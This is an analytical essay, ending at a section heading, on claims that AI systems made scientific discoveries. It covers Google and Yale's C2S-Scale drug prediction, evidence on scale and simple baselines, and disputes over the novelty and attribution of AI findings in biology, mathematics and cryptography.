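Generalist AI claimed a size threshold for robot models without showing that any small model failed at a task. In October 2025, Google and Yale University made a similar claim in biology, but they named a task. Azizi and Perozzi (2025), in *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway*, announced that C2S-Scale 27B, their model of single cells, had identified a drug that makes certain tumour cells more visible to the immune system, but only where an immune signal is already present. They wrote that finding such a drug took conditional reasoning that "appeared to be an emergent capability of scale", because their smaller models could not do it. Researchers then tested the drug on living cells and saw the predicted effect.

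### Cells written as sentences

The data for C2S-Scale come from single-cell RNA sequencing, which measures gene activity by counting the RNA copies of each gene in one cell. Rizvi and colleagues turn these counts into text by listing the names of the active genes from most to least active, and call this list a cell sentence.

Here is an imaginary tumour cell with only four genes, before and after contact with interferon, a signalling protein of the immune system.

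| Gene | Count before | Count after |
|---|---|---|
| ACTB | 50 | 48 |
| SOX2 | 20 | 19 |
| B2M | 8 | 40 |
| HLA-A | 3 | 25 |

To predict a drug's effect, the model receives a cell sentence and a plain-language description of the treatment, then writes the new cell sentence one gene at a time. For example, given "ACTB SOX2 B2M HLA-A", it might write "ACTB B2M HLA-A SOX2". Cells use B2M and HLA-A to build the molecule that displays protein fragments to the immune system, so moving these two names forward means the model predicts more display after treatment.

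Some information is lost on the way. If every count doubled, the sentence would stay the same, and HLA-A could rise from 3 to 7 without overtaking B2M at 8. To get back from positions to numbers, one can fit a line that relates a gene's activity $e$ (on a logarithmic scale) to its position $r$ in the sentence:

$$\hat{e} = a - b \log r$$

*Cell2Sentence C2S*, Bhakthan's AI-generated summary of the October 2025 preprint, gives an $R^2$ of about 0.85 for this conversion, so a gene's position accounts for about 85% of the variation in activity. Shorter sentences lose more information. A version of the model with 410 million parameters concentrates on the 200 most active genes in each cell, according to *Benchmarking Recent Single-Cell Synthetic Data Generation Methods on the OneK1K Dataset* (2026), so it may miss a change in a less active gene.

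Researchers can use an ordinary language model to study single cells, since it has already been trained on scientific text containing many gene names. Rizvi and colleagues trained models of five sizes, the smallest with 410 million parameters, on more than 50 million human and mouse cells. They arranged the data as 150 million examples of tasks such as naming a cell's type or generating a cell of a given type. They also included biological text, such as abstracts of the papers that the cells came from.

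### A search in two contexts

Most cells display fragments of their own proteins on their surface, held in a molecule called MHC class I (in humans, also called HLA class I). Killer T cells inspect these fragments and destroy cells that display abnormal ones. Many tumours reduce this display, called antigen presentation, and so escape detection. Interferon increases antigen presentation, but giving it to patients causes side effects throughout the body and may even help the tumour, as Lee, Klaeger and colleagues (2022) point out in *Reversal of viral and epigenetic HLA class I repression*. A drug that amplified the little interferon already inside a tumour might avoid some of these problems.

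Azizi and Perozzi describe a search for such a drug by computer. The researchers gave C2S-Scale 27B data from two contexts. One consisted of patient samples in which tumour and immune cells still interacted and interferon was present at a low level. The other consisted of cell lines grown in isolation, with no immune cells. The researchers simulated the effect of more than 4,000 drugs in both contexts and looked for drugs that raised antigen presentation only in the first. One can write what they were looking for as

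$$\Delta(d) = \big[m_{\text{imm}}(d) - m_{\text{imm}}(0)\big] - \big[m_{\text{iso}}(d) - m_{\text{iso}}(0)\big]$$

where $m$ is the predicted level of antigen presentation, $d$ is the drug, 0 means no drug, and the subscripts stand for the immune and the isolated context. A drug that works equally well everywhere has a $\Delta$ of zero, however strong it is.

The model predicted a large difference for silmitasertib (CX-4945). This drug blocks CK2, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins. Silmitasertib already existed as a pill, and *Multi-omics characterization of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma identifies molecular subtypes* lists clinical trials of it against bile duct cancer and COVID-19.

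People did much of the thinking in this search. They decided that a drug should depend on interferon, chose the two contexts and defined what counted as a hit, and the model then ranked the drugs. The contexts differ in much more than interferon, since one comes from patients and the other from laboratory dishes. The model may have responded to any of these differences, so its prediction was less specific than the claim the follow-up experiment tested, which was that the drug works if interferon is present.

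### What happened in living cells

The researchers tested silmitasertib on human neuroendocrine cells, a type absent from the model's training data. These cells release hormones in response to nerve signals and can turn cancerous. Azizi and Perozzi report that silmitasertib alone had no effect on MHC class I, a low dose of interferon alone had a modest effect, and the two together produced an increase of "roughly 50%".

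The preprint's own figures are lower, if Bhakthan's summary reports them correctly. They show how much brighter the cells became after the researchers added a fluorescent marker that sticks to MHC class I.

| Cells | Interferon | Dose of silmitasertib (nanomolar) | Increase in MHC class I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkel cell (skin) | Beta | 10 | 13.6% |
| Merkel cell (skin) | Beta | 1,000 | 34.9% |
| Merkel cell (skin) | Gamma | 10 | 24.9% |
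| Merkel cell (skin) | Gamma | 300 | 37.3% |
| Lung | Not specified | 10 | 17.1% |
| Lung | Not specified | 100 | 28.1% |

None of these reaches 50%. The likeliest explanation is that the two sources use different starting points. If the table compares the combination with interferon alone, while the announcement compares it with untreated cells, then interferon's own effect $i$ and the drug's additional effect $s$ multiply:

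$$(1+i)(1+s) = 1.5$$

With $s = 0.373$, interferon alone would have to raise MHC class I by about 9%, which fits "modest". But neither source states the starting point, so the 50% could also come from a different experiment. If the explanation is right, the smaller figures better reflect what the drug adds.

The results in the table are encouraging because the effect appeared in two kinds of cell and with two kinds of interferon, and was always larger at the higher dose. But it is small compared with what interferon can do at full strength. Lee and colleagues exposed 11 cell lines from Merkel cell carcinoma, a skin cancer with little MHC class I, to interferon gamma. In eight of the lines, MHC class I rose by a factor of 2.5 to 12.4, with a median of 5.7. The Google and Yale team kept the interferon dose low on purpose, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale. A drug that blocks another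 protein, USP7, roughly doubled MHC class I in two of the Merkel cell lines without any interferon.

Azizi and Perozzi infer that more MHC class I would make a tumour easier for the immune system to detect. They do not report testing whether T cells killed more of the treated cells, and they call the result an early first step.

### Whether size made the difference

The claim about scale rests on one sentence, in which Azizi and Perozzi write that their smaller models "could not resolve this context-dependent effect". They give no scores for those models and don't say which sizes they tried. The sentence could mean that the smaller models predicted the same effect in both contexts for every drug, or that they predicted differences for some drugs but not for silmitasertib. In the second case, the smaller models' predictions could have been right for drugs that nobody tested.

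Everything else known about these models points to gradual improvement. In the April 2025 version of their paper, Rizvi and colleagues report that performance rose consistently with model size on tasks such as generating cells and identifying cell types and tissues. A search with a cutoff can make a gradual trend look sudden, for the reasons Schaeffer and colleagues gave about language models. Suppose the predicted $\Delta$ for silmitasertib were 0.1 in the smallest model and 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 in the larger ones. With a cutoff at 0.45, only the largest model would have found the drug. Publishing $\Delta$ for all five sizes would show whether this happened.

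The models differ in more than size. Rizvi and colleagues built them on two families of language model, Pythia and Google's Gemma 2. The 410-million-parameter version is a Pythia model and the largest is a Gemma model, which was trained on different text before it was trained on cell data. Some of the knowledge the search required could have come from that text.

Training after the first stage also matters. Bhakthan reports that the researchers fine-tuned models on cells' responses to drugs and to cytokines, the signalling proteins that include interferon. They also used reinforcement learning to reward accurate predictions for particular groups of genes. This raised a measure of ranking accuracy for drugs' effects on cell-death genes by 9.2% in the 410-million-parameter model and by 4.9% in the 1-billion-parameter model. Small models can therefore gain a good deal from targeted training,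 and a fair comparison would give models of every size the same amount of it. If the 27-billion-parameter model was trained on drugs and interferon separately, its prediction of their combined effect also resembles a robot combining learned skills, and size may be only part of the explanation.

A stricter test would be to try each model's top picks in the laboratory. If a fifth of the largest model's picks worked and none of the small models' did, that would be strong evidence that scale helps, whatever the cutoff.

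### What was known about CK2

Azizi and Perozzi call the prediction new because nobody had explicitly reported that silmitasertib raises MHC class I or antigen presentation. The claim is narrow, and two lines of earlier research had come close to it.

Biologists already knew that blocking certain kinases, the class of enzymes that includes CK2, can increase antigen presentation. *Kinase Regulation of Human MHC Class I Molecule Expression on Cancer Cells* (2016) describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed human kinases and looked for changes in the amount of MHC class I on the cell surface. They confirmed that three kinases, MEK, EGFR and RET, reduce this amount. CK2 is not one of the three, but the study made kinase inhibitors reasonable candidates for increasing antigen presentation.

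Cancer researchers had also connected silmitasertib with immunity. The 2022 review *Emerging role of Protein Kinase CK2 in Tumor immunity* explains that the drug leads tumour cells to break down PD-L1, a surface protein that restrains T cells, and that CK2 inhibitors slow tumours more when combined with certain immunotherapies. In the mouse experiments of *CK2B Induces CD8+ T‐Cell Exhaustion through HDAC8‐Mediated Epigenetic Reprogramming*, silmitasertib controlled tumours that had resisted immunotherapy. Removing the mice's CD8+ T cells, which recognize protein fragments held in MHC class I, eliminated much of the benefit of the combined treatment.

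The model therefore added the link to MHC class I and the condition that interferon must be present. An immunologist might well have shortlisted silmitasertib from a list of 4,000 drugs, but probably not for this reason. The model may have drawn on the same literature, because its training included paper abstracts and its underlying language model was trained on far more text. Retraining it on cell data alone and repeating the search would show how much the text contributed. A search of published papers also misses other laboratories' unpublished experiments, so the lack of a published report doesn't show that the effect was unknown.

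### The picks that went untested or unreported

Silmitasertib was one of many candidates. Azizi and Perozzi write that between 10% and 30% of the model's hits had a known connection to the effect, and that the rest were surprises. They do not report how many of the surprises the laboratory tested, or how many of those failed.

The significance of the success depends on how many drugs the researchers tested. Suppose one drug in a hundred on the list really has the effect. If they tested only silmitasertib, they had a 1% chance of succeeding by luck, and the result is impressive. If they tested 50 drugs, they had about a 40% chance of getting at least one success by luck. The share of known hits is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of all 4,000 drugs had a known connection. If 2% did, then 10% to 30% among the hits would be clearly better than chance, but if 20% did, a random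 selection would give a similar share.

Lee and colleagues reported their results more fully. They activated thousands of genes in Merkel cells, listed those that seemed to raise MHC class I, and retested 71 candidates one at a time. Eight more than doubled MHC class I compared with a control. Most candidates fell short even though they came from an experiment on real cells, so a computer search would have to be remarkably good to produce no failures.

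Google and Yale said in October 2025 that teams at Yale were studying the mechanism and testing more predictions. No results from that work seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Google's research site lists the paper by Rizvi and colleagues as a 2025 preprint. There seems to be no peer-reviewed version, and no other laboratory seems to have published a repeat of the silmitasertib experiment.

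Google and Yale released the model, so outsiders could check the computational part of the claim, but the computing time required is an obstacle. *Benchmarking Recent Single-Cell Synthetic Data Generation Methods on the OneK1K Dataset* used the 410-million-parameter version to generate artificial cells. It generated only 1% of the full set, because the whole set was estimated to take several weeks on one graphics processor. The model used in the silmitasertib search is about 66 times as large.

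### Simple formulas that match large cell models

Azizi and Perozzi compare C2S-Scale with smaller versions of the model. They do not say how a method with almost no knowledge of biology would have done on the same search. In this field, many large models have done no better than such methods.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep-learning models. The task was to predict how a cell's gene activity changes after someone alters one or two of its genes. One dataset came from leukaemia cells in which biologists had boosted 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The competing baseline simply added up the two separate effects:

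$$\hat{y}_{AB} = y_0 + (y_A - y_0) + (y_B - y_0)$$

Here $y_0$ is the activity of a gene in untreated cells, and $y_A$ and $y_B$ are its activity when gene $A$ or gene $B$, respectively, is boosted alone. None of the seven models beat this sum, even though the sum used no data on pairs.

Adding effects is impossible if nobody has altered the gene before. For that case Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used a linear model, which *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* adopts as a baseline and writes in this form:

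$$X \approx G\,W\,P^{T} + b$$

$X$ is the table of measured gene activity, each row of $G$ describes one gene with a few numbers, each row of $P$ does the same for one alteration, and $b$ is a constant offset. Training only has to find the matrix $W$, which takes an ordinary computer very little time. The deep-learning models did no better than this model either.

Other groups reached similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), of the drug company Pfizer, report in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that their simple baseline outperformed the leading deep-learning models. In tests on ten datasets with *Systema*, a framework for evaluating such predictions, a plain average over all altered cells performed about as well as three established methods.

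An average can do so well because many alterations have much the same effect on a cell. Suppose that almost any change to a gene stresses the cell and shifts the activity of the same 500 genes, and that each change also shifts 20 others specific to it. A model that always predicts the 500 will score well even if it ignores which gene was altered and misses the other 20, which are the ones that matter for finding drugs.

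*A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* is closer to the silmitasertib case because it deals with a known stimulus in a group of cells left out of training. On four datasets, a method without a neural network matched or outperformed the deep models.

None of these studies tested C2S-Scale. According to Bhakthan, its developers found that it outperformed scGen, CellOT and scGPT on unseen combinations of cytokines. But scGPT failed to beat simple addition in the study by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, and the calibration study tested scGen, so outperforming these two does not show that C2S-Scale would beat a simple baseline.

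Simple addition would miss the silmitasertib result. If the drug alone does nothing and interferon alone adds 9%, addition predicts 9% for the combination, far below the observed 50%. A model that could reliably find such interactions would be worth using instead of addition, but the seven models that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and were usually wrong when they did. C2S-Scale got one such case right, but showing that it can do so regularly would require a list of its tested predictions, both hits and misses.

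Defenders of large cell models question the measures used in these comparisons. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, cites many benchmarks in which simple baselines were competitive. It also cites newer ones that found measures on which foundation models do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out". The review argues that the choice of measure should depend on how the model will be used. A drug company that can test 20 compounds cares about the top of the ranking, and average error over thousands of genes is a poor measure of how accurate that part is.

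Training data may matter more than the type of model. Most large cell models learn mainly from undisturbed cells, while *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* presents one that learns from experiments in which researchers altered cells. The paper reports better predictions than several established methods, including ones built on scGPT and Geneformer. The comparison was more limited for drugs because none of the other methods could predict the effects of chemicals. The wider debate has a similar gap, since most of the evidence for simple baselines concerns altered genes, while C2S-Scale's best-known success involves a drug.

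### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Even a model that beats every baseline may not have learned how the system works. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, using a case in which everyone knows the right answer. They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict accurately where a planet would go next. The force behind those paths follows Newton's law of gravitation:

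$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

$m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on a small number of examples to predict the force on a planet. A model that had organized its knowledge of orbits around this law should have needed few examples, but this model's predicted forces were badly wrong. When the researchers searched for a formula to describe the predictions, they got one that made no physical sense, and the formula changed with each sample of solar systems.

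One reply is that the training never required the network to compute forces. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses almost 80 years before Newton published the law that explains them, and a network trained to predict positions can likewise predict orbits without learning the law. Poor results after fine-tuning show that the network doesn't readily use the law for a new task, but they don't prove that it contains no trace of it.

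A later paper, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), suggests that the outcome depends on how researchers set up the training. When a transformer treated positions as continuous numbers and trained on slightly noisy paths, it learned to fit ellipses. When researchers also limited its input to the most recent positions, it had no long path to fit a curve to, and it formed an internal representation of the force instead. So the failure that Vafa and colleagues found is not a fixed limit of such networks. But the researchers had to know which law they were looking for in order to choose those restrictions, and nobody knows the corresponding laws for a cell.

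An accurate prediction of a drug's effect is enough to choose which drug to test next. Understanding why the drug has that effect starts to matter when conditions change, for instance from cells in a dish to a patient.

Researchers could use silmitasertib to test whether C2S-Scale has learned why a drug has its effect. According to Bhakthan's summary, the proposed explanation is that silmitasertib acts through two proteins, STAT1 and IRF1, to lower the amount of interferon a cell needs to switch on its MHC class I genes. One of the Merkel cell lines that Lee and colleagues grew, MCC-350, does not activate STAT1 when exposed to interferon. If the explanation is right, silmitasertib should do little or nothing in that line, even with interferon present, but should work in lines that respond normally. Researchers could use C2S-Scale to predict the drug's effect in both kinds of line before running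 the experiment. If it predicted the same increase in MHC class I in both, it would probably have learned that the drug, interferon and MHC class I are associated, without learning why.

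## Whether a scientific finding made by AI is new

Azizi and Perozzi called the effect of silmitasertib new because nobody had reported it in print. Scientists argued over several other AI findings in 2025 and 2026, partly about what "new" means.

### Four kinds of novelty

An AI system retrieves a known result when it repeats something already in print, perhaps in different words. It rediscovers an unpublished result when someone else already has it in a notebook or draft. It combines published pieces when every part of the result is in print but nobody has put them together. It adds a new idea when the result depends on a step nobody had taken before.

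| Case | What existed beforehand | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a known result | The result, in print | Search the literature for the result and for equivalent statements of it |
| Rediscovering an unpublished result | The result, in someone's drafts or data | Compare dated records, and check whether the system could have had access to them |
| Combining published pieces | All the parts, but not the whole | Trace each step to its earliest source |
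| Adding a new idea | At most some of the parts | Look for a necessary step that has no earlier source |

A finding can belong to more than one category. If a system combines published pieces into a result that somebody had already found but not published, the finding is both a combination and a rediscovery.

None of these tests is conclusive. A literature search can miss a theorem that another field proved in different terms. Nobody can prove that a step has no earlier source, although the claim gets stronger as more specialists look for one and fail. The answer also depends on how large a "piece" is. If a single logical step counts as a piece, every proof is a combination of familiar pieces and none would be new. A workable rule is to count as a piece whatever specialists would expect an author to cite.

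Steps are easier to trace in mathematics because a proof has to contain all of them. A hypothesis in biology may be a single sentence, and the reasons a language model gives for it may not be what produced it.

### What discovery requires of the discoverer

In 1974, farmers digging a well in Shaanxi, China, struck pieces of pottery that turned out to belong to the Terracotta Army. The find was new to archaeology, but most people wouldn't say the farmers had made a scientific discovery. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman ask what the farmers lacked, because AI systems might lack it too.

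Philosophers have usually held that a discoverer needs certain mental capacities, such as skill in the field, awareness of the limits of that skill, or knowledge broad enough to apply to other problems. The philosopher Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini argued in 2025 that AI systems can't make discoveries because they lack the necessary skill and self-awareness. A language model can generate reasons for its output, but nobody can be sure that those reasons led to the output.

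Duede and Friedman cite the discovery of pulsars in reply. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, then a second-year doctoral student, noticed a bit of "scruff" in the recordings from a new radio telescope. It came from one patch of sky and repeated at regular intervals. She couldn't explain it or judge its importance, but she kept collecting data and showed it to her supervisor, Antony Hewish. If a discoverer must understand a finding's significance, then Bell Burnell did not discover the pulsar, a conclusion Duede and Friedman consider absurd. A defender of the older view could answer that she did have a relevant skill, since she knew the recordings well enough to see that this one was odd and knew to look again.

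They propose that a discovery reveals or bridges an "epistemic gap", a gap in what people know. Bell Burnell revealed one, because existing theory did not account for her signal. The palaeontologists who found the fossil *Tiktaalik* in 2004 bridged one, because they were looking for an intermediate between fish and four-legged animals and knew roughly which rocks should contain it.

The main AI example in *Epistemic Gaps* is a rule for packing items of different sizes into as few bins as possible, when each item has to go into a bin before the next one arrives. A standard rule, best-fit, puts each item where it leaves the least space. Researchers had a language model write new rules as short programs, tested the programs automatically, and gave the best ones back to the model to improve. They repeated this about a million times. The resulting rule gives every bin a score, then changes the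 score $S$ of the bin that best-fit would choose:

$$S^{*} = S \cdot s - (r-s)^4$$

Here $s$ is the size of the item and $r$ is the space in that bin before the item goes in. A leftover gap of 1 lowers the bin's score by one point and a gap of 5 lowers it by 625, so the rule favours the tightest bin mainly when the fit is nearly exact. This avoids small gaps that no later item can fill. Nobody had considered this rule, although best-fit is one of its parts. Duede and Friedman credit the AI system with discovering it, even though the system had no general understanding of mathematics.

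On this view, discovery requires very little of the discoverer, but its supporters still want to exclude some cases and have trouble doing so. Duede and Friedman say that a child who falls through a hole into a buried Roman palace hasn't discovered it, because falling doesn't count as succeeding at revealing anything. They exclude pocket calculators because the AI systems "figured out how" to bridge a gap and a calculator does not. Both exclusions depend on how the finder reached the result, which is close to the kind of condition they reject.

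The account also leaves open whose knowledge must have the gap. If one laboratory has found the answer but not published it, the gap has closed only for that laboratory's members.

### An answer the London team already had

In early 2025 Google presented its AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents that draft, criticize and rank hypotheses. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's purpose as proposing "demonstrably novel" hypotheses that build on earlier evidence. Two of the co-authors, José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London, tried the system on a problem their team had already solved.

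Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium. Bacteria also carry stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which build their own heads and use them to move to other bacteria. A phage tail normally fits only some kinds of bacteria, yet cf-PICIs had spread across species. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) write in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that experiments to find out how had taken years. The experiments showed that cf-PICIs use tails from many different phages. The team had not published this when they put the question to the AI co-scientist, which produced the same explanation within two days and ranked it first.

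Along with its question, the team gave the system its own 2023 paper, which had already shown that cf-PICIs take their tails from phages. The system still had to infer that the tails could come from phages that infect different species. Penadés said all the pieces were already in print. The co-scientist therefore rediscovered an unpublished result by combining published findings.

Comparing the co-scientist's two days with the researchers' several years is misleading, because the researchers spent most of those years on experiments and the co-scientist did none. It produced the hypothesis, which the researchers could recognize as right only because they had done the experiments. They also gave it a well-chosen question, and knowing which question to ask is a good part of solving a problem like this.

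The design is still a clever test of the system. A model can't have memorized an unpublished answer, and the researchers didn't have to wait years to learn whether the hypothesis was correct. They could extend the test by asking the same question without supplying the 2023 paper. If the explanation then ranked lower or disappeared, much of the credit would belong to the input. A single question also can't establish a success rate, which would take a few dozen unpublished results from different laboratories.

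Gottweis and colleagues also assessed the other hypotheses in the top five and report that some opened new lines of research in their laboratories. Penadés said his team had never thought of one of them, which makes it a better candidate for novelty than the famous one, although it began as a suggestion rather than a result.

### Repeats in the DNA of viruses

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found a new enzyme system in phages. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude worked from "only high-level direction from our scientists".

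In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe choosing a family of enzymes, the reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA and have many uses in biotechnology. They had Claude agents survey the DNA around these enzymes, using a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents gathered more than 200,000 of the enzymes, narrowed them to 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. The whole search took under a day.

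One of the 20 systems, which Anthropic named ART, has a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene beside it, and a long row of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 letters of DNA. ART has been compared to the gene-editing tool CRISPR because CRISPR comes from a bacterial system that also has a row of repeats. In laboratory tests, human scientists found that when a phage infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, the cells copy the row into separate short RNA molecules. So the repeats probably do something, but nobody knows what. Yoon and colleagues had not shown that the enzyme is active.

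Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, but Anthropic presented the row of repeats and the partner gene as new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already known about the repeats for more than a year. According to his account in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), he came across the enzymes in 2022 and the team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". They had published none of this. Mestre told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

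*Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Irish Times, reports that the dispute became more serious because the Copenhagen team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation on a private Claude account and worried that Anthropic had used them to train later models. Anthropic told the Times that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. It did not answer CNN's request for comment. Mestre does not allege deliberate copying and says he can't prove any. He thinks it more likely that people's knowledge and direction shaped the search to a greater degree than the word "autonomous" suggests.

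If Mestre's team let outsiders compare its dated drafts with Anthropic's report, that could settle whether the team had the finding first, but not whether its work influenced Claude. A partial check for influence would be to ask the model, with no internet access, about details that appear only in the drafts, such as the nickname. A correct answer would be damaging for Anthropic, but a wrong one would count only slightly in the company's favour, because models retain little of what appears only once in their training data.

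There is some evidence that Claude found the repeats independently. Yoon and colleagues report that the session transcripts show Claude looking directly at the DNA and recognizing the repeats, and they connect this to internal signals in the model that respond to repeated DNA in general. A model that can spot repeats by reading a sequence could find these without anyone's dissertation. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times that many people in the field knew about such systems, which also makes it plausible that several groups would find the same pattern separately. Based on what both sides have made public, this looks most like the rediscovery of an unpublished result, if Mestre's account is accurate.

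The model's share of the work varied by stage. Bot Mutiny points out that Anthropic's announcement described the scientists' role as only the first prompt and the laboratory work, while the technical report describes a second phase in which "the authors directed the analysis" and Claude wrote and ran the code. The agents had already flagged the repeats by then, so the claim of autonomy is better supported for noticing the pattern than for characterizing it. Even in the first phase, people had chosen the enzyme family. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told CNN that such systems do good "grunt work" when experts direct them, and noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

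Some biologists objected to the word "discovery" on other grounds. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, cites a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. That standard would also deny Bell Burnell credit for discovering pulsars. Researchers noticed CRISPR's repeats in 1987, about 20 years before others showed that they belong to a bacterial immune system, and historians credit both groups. But odd patterns are common in DNA, and most never lead to an important finding. If ART turns out to be one of those, there was little to discover, and the number of the other 19 reports that hold up would be a better measure of the method than this one.

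### A group that is not sofic

In mathematics it is easier to see what a result consists of. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI released ten results from Astra, a language model it was still testing. One answered a well-known question in group theory, the study of sets whose elements can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube.

The question was whether every group is "sofic", which roughly means that shuffles of finitely many objects can imitate it as closely as one likes. To measure how far apart two shuffles $\sigma$ and $\tau$ of $n$ objects are, mathematicians take the share of objects that they send to different places:

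$$d(\sigma,\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\, i : \sigma(i) \neq \tau(i) \,\}\bigr|$$

A group is sofic if, for any finite set of its elements and any small $\varepsilon > 0$, one can assign a shuffle $\varphi(g)$ to each element $g$ so that

$$d\bigl(\varphi(g)\varphi(h),\, \varphi(gh)\bigr) < \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad d\bigl(\varphi(g),\, \varphi(h)\bigr) > 1-\varepsilon \ \text{ for } g \neq h$$

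for all $g$ and $h$ in the set. In words, multiplying shuffles almost matches multiplying elements, and different elements get shuffles that disagree almost everywhere. Mathematicians had proved that many groups are sofic, and nobody had found one that isn't. Astra's proof shows that at least one exists.

The theorem is correct and new, so the AI did not retrieve it. The dispute is over whether the parts of the proof are new. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the key step combines ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned by the result until he read it as closely as he would a human's proof. He and some colleagues then found it less novel than it first appeared. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, was more generous and called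 the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

OpenAI had said in its announcement that there had been no progress on the main result for any of the ten problems in at least a decade. The two earlier papers contradict that, and the company later changed the wording. Fournier-Facio thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to credit the ideas in the paper itself, and blames the publicity. A harsher complaint concerns another of the ten results, which improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fill a space of 1,000 or more dimensions. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University says the proof relies, without attribution, on an argument that he and a collaborator published in 2016. OpenAI replied that it takes responsibility for correctness and meets the standards expected of human mathematicians, and that it would make small updates to the paper.

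Whether a result is new doesn't depend on how well it credits earlier work. The non-sofic group would be just as new with perfect citations. But poor citation makes novelty hard to judge, because a reader who doesn't know the 2016 and 2019 papers will take the ideas borrowed from them for the model's own.

One can roughly judge how hard a combination was to find by how long its last piece had been in print and who was looking. For the non-sofic group, the last piece had been in print for seven years, during which specialists who knew the question well, including Thom, had access to both papers. The step is therefore hard to dismiss as obvious, even though it looks elementary afterwards. The last piece of the co-scientist's combination was two years old, and the people who had written it had already gone further on their own.

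### Two proofs from the same model

The gap was much shorter in a cryptography case from 2026. Unclonable encryption uses the fact that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. The aim is to encrypt a message so that a thief can't split the encrypted version into two parts that both reveal the message once the key becomes known. For a message of a single bit, one can state the goal as

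$$\Pr[\text{both accomplices recover the bit}] \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

with $\varepsilon$ negligibly small. The thief can always reach one half by handing everything to one accomplice and letting the other guess, so the condition means that no cleverer split helps. Earlier schemes were either inefficient or secure only under extra assumptions.

Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, and Amit Sahai, a professor at UCLA, both heard a speaker pose an open problem at the same institute in Berkeley. About two weeks later they submitted separate solutions on the same day, three hours and 18 minutes apart, according to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*. Both used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Ragavan let it work for two hours at a time, checked its progress and redirected it. Sahai and his co-author, Prabhanjan Ananth of UC Santa Barbara, ran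 the model inside a UCLA system that has AI models propose solutions and criticize them. Both papers credit the model with the core ideas.

Just before posting the paper, Ananth remembered seeing the scheme somewhere. Anne Broadbent of the University of Ottawa and several collaborators had published essentially the same construction earlier that year. The finding was new only in its proof that the scheme offers the stronger security researchers had been looking for. Broadbent said that in hindsight the scheme was an obvious thing to look into, and felt that her field had handed the model the problem "on a silver platter".

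It is unclear whether the model recalled the scheme or worked it out independently. To find out, one would check whether the Broadbent paper came out before the model's training cutoff and whether the model could search the web. Either way, it was lucky that Ananth remembered the paper. A team less familiar with the field could have published the scheme as its own without knowing it already existed.

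When two people reach the same result separately, others usually infer that each had real insight. That inference is weaker here because both teams asked the same model about the same question. Their agreement does show that the model could solve the problem under quite different supervision, which suggests that neither team's way of working was essential. If anyone with access to the model could have obtained the proof that month, the people who asked first deserve credit mainly for choosing the problem and for checking and explaining the answer.

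Some scientists would give the model itself no credit because it has no standing in their community. It can't defend a result at a conference or answer for an error. Duede and Friedman grant that most AI systems lack such standing, but they consider this a fact about current institutions, not about discovery. Their example is Ignaz Semmelweis, who found that hand-washing prevents deadly infections after childbirth. His colleagues rejected his work, but he had still made the discovery. Duede and Friedman do not propose giving AI systems prizes, and they accept that expecting discoverers to explain their findings helps keep others from wasting time on unimportant ones. The cryptography case adds another reason for this expectation, which is that somebody has to know the field well enough to notice that part of a result is old.

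### Whether recombination is discovery

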